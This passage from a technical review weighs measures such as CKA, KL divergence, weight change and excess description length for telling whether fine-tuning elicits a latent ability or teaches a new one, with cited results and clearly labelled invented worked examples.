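Researchers sometimes look for what a model learned in the layers that changed most. The same 2026 study tested this approach on four models with 124 million to 7 billion weights: GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of each model on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, with two datasets for each task.

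They measured change by how much each head's attention pattern differed from the base model's, using KL divergence, and by the CKA of each layer. To find the components that matter for a task, they used edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between components. They ran the fine-tuned model on a normal input and on a damaged one, for example "a sometimes tedious film" with the word "tedious" masked. The score of a connection into component v is roughly

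(effect on the answer of a small change in v's input) × (how much damaging the prompt changes that input).

They kept the 400 connections with the highest scores and added up the scores in each layer.

CKA showed the largest changes in roughly the last tenth of each network. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention had changed most. The researchers measured this concentration on a scale from 0 (a single layer) to 1 (an even spread over all layers), and the important connections scored between 0.40 and 0.74. In a 16-layer model, an even spread over four layers would score 0.5. The researchers describe the two patterns as "largely uncorrelated" and elsewhere as weakly correlated, but they base the comparison on layer-by-layer charts and report no correlation coefficient.

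The 400 connections clearly matter. Keeping only those connections preserved at least 90% of the original performance, and replacing their signals with signals from the damaged prompt cut performance by 79% to 86%. However, replacing the signals of 400 random connections also cut it by 44% to 67%, which suggests that the intervention is quite disruptive wherever researchers apply it.

This is reasonable evidence against treating the most changed layer as the most important one, but weaker evidence that the large changes contributed nothing to the gain. The scores identify what the fine-tuned model uses to do the task, and much of that may have worked well before fine-tuning and so needed little change. To find the source of the improvement, researchers would need to score the differences between the two models, for instance by copying activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model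 one layer at a time.

Some large changes were damage to other abilities. After Llama-3.2-1B learned to classify film reviews, its score on one translation test fell by 99%. In another experiment, the group fine-tuned two of the models on one task while freezing the components it shared with a second task. Performance on the second task was better than after ordinary fine-tuning in every case, by between 2% and 84%. These figures cover only the second task, so we can't tell from them how much learning the first task depended on changing those components.

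### Memorised random labels

A network can learn something that is certainly new but useless. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues gave the training images in CIFAR-10 random labels, so a photograph of a frog might be labeled a truck. An ordinary image network learned all the labels, but it did no better than guessing on new images.

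Each of the 50,000 training images has one of ten labels drawn at random, so the labels contain 50,000 × log₂10, or about 166,000 bits. The network must have stored them during training, because it could not have predicted them from the images. If any knowledge that the network lacked counts as new learning, this is a clear case of it, and the conclusion of the large-change argument would be correct.

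But most people who ask whether fine-tuning taught a model something want to know what the model can now do with new inputs. Here fine-tuning adds no such ability, so a measure based on predictive information, such as excess description length, should be near zero. A large change could therefore mean that the model stored new information without gaining any new ability. The change might not even need to be large, since at 2 bits per weight, about 83,000 weights could hold all the labels, and that is a tiny fraction of the weights in a language model.

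### When the change was necessary

Freezing experiments provide the best support for the large-change argument. If researchers freeze the layers that changed most and the gain disappears, the change can't have been just noise or rearrangement without effect. This happened with Radiya-Dixit and Wang's BERT on paraphrases and, to a lesser degree, with the molecular networks. Zhu and colleagues also found that training only the principal weights markedly reduced accuracy in reinforcement learning.

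These experiments rule out most of the failures of step 2, but they do not settle step 3. A base model may already contain the answers to a set of questions but fail because it never writes them in the required format. Freezing its layers would prevent it from learning the format and eliminate the whole gain, even though fine-tuning taught it none of the answers. Parsing with BERT is a less artificial example. Freezing hurt performance most on that task, even though the base model already represented most of the grammatical relations.

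Password-locked models are the clearest example. Such a model would stay locked if researchers froze every layer during fine-tuning, so fine-tuning has to change the weights to unlock it, but the model already had the ability that this change brings out.

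## What the measures predict, and which controls make them informative

A measure that can't separate elicitation from new learning may still predict other properties of a fine-tuned model. Researchers have tested this most directly for forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns a new task.

### Predicting forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones in handwritten images and to recognise items of clothing. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. The network answered each digit image with a digit, which counted as correct if it was odd or even like the digit shown. For a picture of a 4, answers of 0, 2 or 8 were all correct, so networks with equal scores could have very different outputs.

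By varying the learning rate and other settings, the group obtained about 500 networks for each training method, including some saved partway through training. For each measure of change, they fitted a curve that predicts forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for:

| Measure of change from the base model | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the digit task, weighted by the base model's outputs | 0.96 |
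| KL divergence on the digit task, weighted by the fine-tuned model's outputs | 0.93 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |
| Activation change, two versions | 0.52 and 0.55 |

KL divergence calculated only on digit images predicted the damage to clothing recognition almost perfectly. The weight measures did much worse, since large weight changes sometimes caused no forgetting and small ones sometimes caused a lot.

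The group also worked out which correct labels would keep the outputs closest to the base model's, and used those for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting networks forgot less than networks trained by reinforcement learning, which in turn forgot less than those trained on arbitrary correct labels. This supports the role of KL divergence more strongly than the correlation does, because the researchers deliberately changed how far the outputs moved.

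In language models, the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker, with an R² of 0.71. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker relationship. They fine-tuned two small chat models on three tasks with three methods each, and the correlation across the 18 results was 0.52. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight-line fit, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a curve.

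Part of the gap comes from combining tasks with very different scales. KL divergence reached 1,255 on an arithmetic puzzle but never exceeded 50 on multiple-choice questions. Taking the logarithm of each KL value raises the correlation for the same 18 results to about 0.62, which is still much too weak to call the relationship a law. One model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after supervised training on the multiple-choice questions, with a KL divergence of 39, but lost nothing after reinforcement learning on the puzzle, with a KL divergence of 71. Within each task, though, reinforcement learning always produced the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting.

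Even a perfect predictor of forgetting would not show whether fine-tuning elicited an ability the model already had or added a new one. Forgetting is the loss of old abilities, and a model can learn the date of the invented lighthouse fire without losing any of them.

KL divergence doesn't distinguish elicitation from new learning. Suppose fine-tuning elicits French from a base model that begins its answer in French once in 1,000 attempts, and teaches it that a fire happened in 1911, a year it had guessed equally rarely. If fine-tuning makes both responses certain, the KL divergence, weighted by the fine-tuned model's outputs, is log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits, in each case. This assumes that the base model, once it has begun an answer in French, would continue it in the same way as the fine-tuned model.

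Shenfeld and colleagues also compared language models that had reached similar accuracy on a new task. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, a variant of CKA that considers only close neighbours gave a similarity to the base model of 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Because the models had similar accuracy, this gap suggests that the score does not track how much of the task a model has learned. The supervised models may also have learned other things from their training answers, which stronger models had written. That would be another reason not to treat the score as a measure of the new ability.

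### Testing similarity scores against behaviour

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* tests whether similarity scores track differences in what networks can do. The paper deletes directions from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance. It counts the change as detectable once the altered layer is farther from the original than the same layer in a BERT model pretrained from different random weights.

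CKA passed that threshold only when 97% of the directions had been removed. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier reading the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes distance passed it with about 85% removed and accuracy at 70%, and a weighted version of canonical correlation passed it with about 55% removed and accuracy at 75%.

A second test in the same study, more directly relevant to fine-tuning, used 100 copies of one BERT model that differed only in the random seed of their fine-tuning. All were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and they did about equally well on ordinary examples. On examples where relying on words shared by the two sentences gives the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 0% to nearly 60%.

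The researchers took the copy that did best on the trick examples and used activations on ordinary sentences to measure how far the other copies were from it. The rank correlation between this distance and the gap in accuracy was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.57 for weighted canonical correlation, so the measures gave some information about behaviour on inputs not used to calculate them. But when the models also differed in pretraining seed, the correlations with accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning were only 0.03 to 0.12.

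Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, ran the broadest comparison, with 24 measures, six tests and 14 kinds of network. No measure won throughout. Linear CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. Even first place in language meant mixed results, as these scores for BERT models fine-tuned on film reviews show:

| Test | CKA | SVCCA | Procrustes | Best of 24 |
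|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with differences in accuracy | −0.06 | −0.08 | −0.14 | 0.35 |
| Correlation with differences in outputs | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Separating models trained on true and random labels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Separating models that rely on different shortcuts | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Correlation with the distance between layers | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

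In every row, 1 is a perfect score. The models in the third row had learned either to recognise positive reviews or to memorise labels that were partly or wholly unrelated to the text. CKA separated these groups poorly. A measure that aligns the neurons and compares their activations separated them almost perfectly, but it tracked accuracy no better than CKA did. Klabunde and colleagues examined only the last hidden layer, so the rankings might differ at other layers.

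*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports consistent trends between the CKA of pairs of models and how those models behave when they interact, across four versions of CKA. In simulations of simple linear networks, however, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) found that one network's activations could predict another's well even when the two computed different functions. How well they did so depended mainly on whether the representations were task-specific.

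None of these tests compared elicitation with new learning. A measure that matches layers or predicts outputs well can still fail to distinguish the two, so researchers have to test for that separately.

### How much one score should change a belief

The value of a score as evidence depends on how often it would appear in each case. Bayes' rule expresses this as

odds after = odds before × P(score | elicitation) / P(score | new learning),

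where P(score | elicitation) is the probability of getting that score if fine-tuning only elicited the ability. The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the score looks.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 95% of elicitation runs give a CKA above 0.95, and 90% of new-learning runs do too. The ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the probability of elicitation at 51%. The other rows show how this changes if high scores are rarer after new learning:

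| Elicitation runs above 0.95 | New-learning runs above 0.95 | Likelihood ratio | Probability of elicitation, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 51% |
| 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 90% |

Papers that use the small-change argument usually report only that the score was high, which fits any of these rows. For CKA on general text, the first row is probably the most realistic. All six derivatives of Llama-2-7B scored above 0.99, although some had been trained on over 100,000 times as much new text as others.

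With the invented figures in the first row, a low score would be more informative than a high one. A CKA below 0.95 would occur in 5% of elicitation runs and 10% of new-learning runs, so observing one would reduce the probability of elicitation from 50% to 33%. That change is still modest, and such scores would be rare.

Combining several weak measures adds little evidence. Three independent measures, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise the probability from 50% to only 54%. Real measures are not independent, because a low learning rate shortens the weight distance, increases sparsity and usually keeps CKA high. Three readings that suggest a small change may therefore all reflect the same training setting.

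### Reference runs with a known answer

To estimate a likelihood ratio, researchers need fine-tuning runs in which they already know whether the model had the ability before training. Password-locked models, such as those Hofstätter and colleagues used, can supply cases where fine-tuning elicits an existing ability, while invented facts and arbitrary ciphers can supply cases where the model learns something new.

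These two groups also differ in ways unrelated to novelty. For example, learning the facts may take more training steps than the unlocking, and a difference in weight distance would then mostly reflect the number of steps. The runs should therefore use the same number of steps, learning rate, optimiser and amount of text.

A better design starts with two copies of one base model. The researcher teaches the first copy a skill and gives the second the same amount of training on something unrelated. Both copies then receive identical fine-tuning on a task that needs the skill. This fine-tuning mostly elicits an existing skill in the first copy, while the second has to learn it. Any consistent difference in the measure must come from what the copies learned earlier, because everything else is the same. Donoway and colleagues describe a similar experiment, in which they taught models multiplication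 before fine-tuning them on a related task.

The reference runs also have to resemble the run under study. Undoing a lock that someone added by fine-tuning may take only a small change to the model, whereas bringing out an ability that pretraining left poorly organised might take a larger one. The training data in both groups should be equally varied. If only the new-learning runs had a single theme, a measure could separate the groups by detecting the traces of narrow training described in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

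With enough reference runs, researchers can report how well a measure separates the groups. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) did this for families of models using d′, the difference between the average scores for same-family and different-family pairs, divided by the scores' typical spread. CKA had a d′ of 3.91, Procrustes alignment 2.96 and SVCCA 1.02.

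If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off halfway between the averages misclassifies about 2.5% of pairs when d′ is 3.91 and about 30% when d′ is 1.02. The corresponding likelihood ratios are about 39 and 2.3, so the choice of measure could decide whether a result is nearly conclusive or only suggestive. These values are for telling model families apart, which is probably much easier than telling new learning from elicitation within one family.

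A handful of reference runs isn't enough to support a high ratio. If none of 20 new-learning runs scored above 0.95, the true rate of such scores could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Even if 95% of elicitation runs score that high, the ratio might be only about 7.

### Controls on the measurement

Reference runs reveal how informative a measure is, but they don't make it any better. Several other controls can reduce the errors that make elicitation and new learning look alike:

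- **Inputs:** Use more inputs than the layer has dimensions, to avoid the spurious similarity that *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) also warns of, and draw many of them from the fine-tuning task. General text can go in a second set, to show whether the change is confined to the task. Scores for shuffled inputs and for an unrelated model give the floor.
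- **Several norms:** Report the Frobenius and spectral norms of the update together with its singular values, and use Procrustes distance alongside CKA. A disagreement between them may mean that the change is confined to a few directions.
- **32-bit weights:** Compare the float32 master copies of the weights, because rounding to bfloat16 hides small changes.
- **Removal:** Undo the part of the change that the measure picked out, and test whether the new performance disappears. Undo a random part of the same size as well, because almost any large enough edit will damage a network.
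- **Transplanting:** Copy the changed weights into the base model, or copy activations by patching, and test whether the new performance appears.

Removal and transplanting are the most useful of these because they connect the measured change to the performance that needs explaining. If the ability remains after the largest changes are undone, their size was irrelevant to it. Like freezing experiments, though, they can't show whether the ability is new.

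### Counting the information that training supplied

Donoway and colleagues' excess description length (EDL) estimates how many bits of useful information a model took from its training examples, without measuring the network's internals. An ability the model already had should need few bits, while a complicated new one should need many.

The idea comes from data compression. A sender and a receiver have identical copies of the base model and the same training questions, but only the sender has the answers. The sender transmits the answers one at a time, encoding each with the model's predictions. An answer with probability p under the model takes −log₂ p bits, so an answer with probability 1/16 takes 4 bits and one with probability 1 takes none. After each answer, both train their copies on it identically, so later answers usually take fewer bits.

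If ℓᵢ is the cost of answer i just before the model trains on it, and L is the final model's average cost on fresh examples, then

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L.

The sum is the total number of bits needed to send the training answers. The subtracted part is the number of bits still needed to send n similar answers after training. The difference is the information that the model absorbed and can use on new examples.

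Here are three invented runs with four training examples each. The model always starts by giving the right answer a probability of 1/16:

| Run | Cost of the four answers, in bits | Final cost on fresh examples | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent ability | 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.0 − 4 × 0.2 = 4.2 |
| Absent ability | 4, 3.8, 3.2, 2.6 | 2.0 | 13.6 − 4 × 2.0 = 5.6 |
| Random answers | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 16 − 4 × 4 = 0 |

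With the latent ability, the model needs little more than the first example to identify the task. It absorbs 4.2 bits of information, and its loss on fresh examples falls by 3.8 bits. With the absent ability, it absorbs more information, but its loss falls by only 2 bits.

The random answers score zero because nothing in them helps with new examples. EDL would stay near zero even if the model memorised all four, as the image network did with its random labels. Weight distance can't distinguish this kind of memorisation from learning that helps with new examples.

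The trend in EDL per example is more informative than a single total. To compute it, we use the number of bits needed to encode the next answer as an estimate of the number needed per fresh example at that point. In the latent run, EDL per example falls from 3.5 bits after one example to 1.95, 1.4 and 1.05. In the absent run, it rises from 0.2 bits to 0.7, 1.07 and 1.4, because each example makes the next ones more useful.

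Donoway and colleagues report the same contrast in real models with 1 to 14 billion weights, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. As the training set grew, EDL per token fell steadily for elicitation but rose at first for new learning. When they taught a model multiplication beforehand, a task that had looked like new learning then looked like elicitation, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. When they shuffled the answers, EDL dropped to nearly zero.

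The multiplication experiment is particularly valuable because the researchers changed what the model already knew, and the measure changed as predicted. The studies described so far report no comparable result for CKA or update sparsity. *Bits That Count* extends the tests to reading comprehension, science questions and following instructions, and reports that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than new learning to reach comparable performance.

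EDL also predicts how large an update has to be. Small add-ons began to do worse than full fine-tuning once they had to absorb about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight for elicitation, and more than 1 bit per weight for new learning. In a related result, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of weights recovered 95% of the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version. The important quantity here is how much an update can hold, as in the information-limit argument for 13 trained parameters.

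### Where the count can mislead

EDL depends on the training method as well as on the model and the data. Suppose the model in the latent run had trained at too low a learning rate, so that the four answers took 4, 3, 1.5 and 0.5 bits to encode before the model reached the same final level of 0.2 bits per answer. EDL would be 9 − 0.8 = 8.2 bits, nearly twice as much, although the ability was just as latent. EDL per example would also rise at first, from 1 to 2 and then 2.33 bits, as if the model were learning something new. EDL therefore needs reference runs with the same settings, just as weight distance does.

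A small piece of new knowledge can cause the opposite error. If a model learned the date of the lighthouse fire from the first document, that document might add 10 bits to the EDL and the later ones almost none. EDL per example would then fall from 10 bits to 5 to 3.3 over the first three documents, which is the pattern for elicitation, even though the fact is new by construction. EDL is better suited to broad skills, which should take many examples to teach.

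Rare skills also contribute little to the average. If fine-tuning saves 4 bits on 1% of test questions and nothing on the rest, the average saving is only 0.04 bits per question. CKA has the same weakness, and the remedy for both measures is to test on questions that need the skill.

The format of replies can also distort EDL. A model that has to begin every reply with "The answer is" will quickly learn those words, which adds EDL early in training that is unrelated to the ability being measured. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the words of the answer itself.

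EDL also can't show how a model's predictions improved. A model that learned a shortcut from the data could absorb as many bits as one that learned the intended method, if the shortcut also worked on the test questions.

So far, EDL applies only to supervised fine-tuning, because calculating it requires a fixed set of correct responses. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and receives scores for them. Reinforcement learning has prompted many of the recent claims about small changes, but Donoway and colleagues say that extending EDL to it will take further work.
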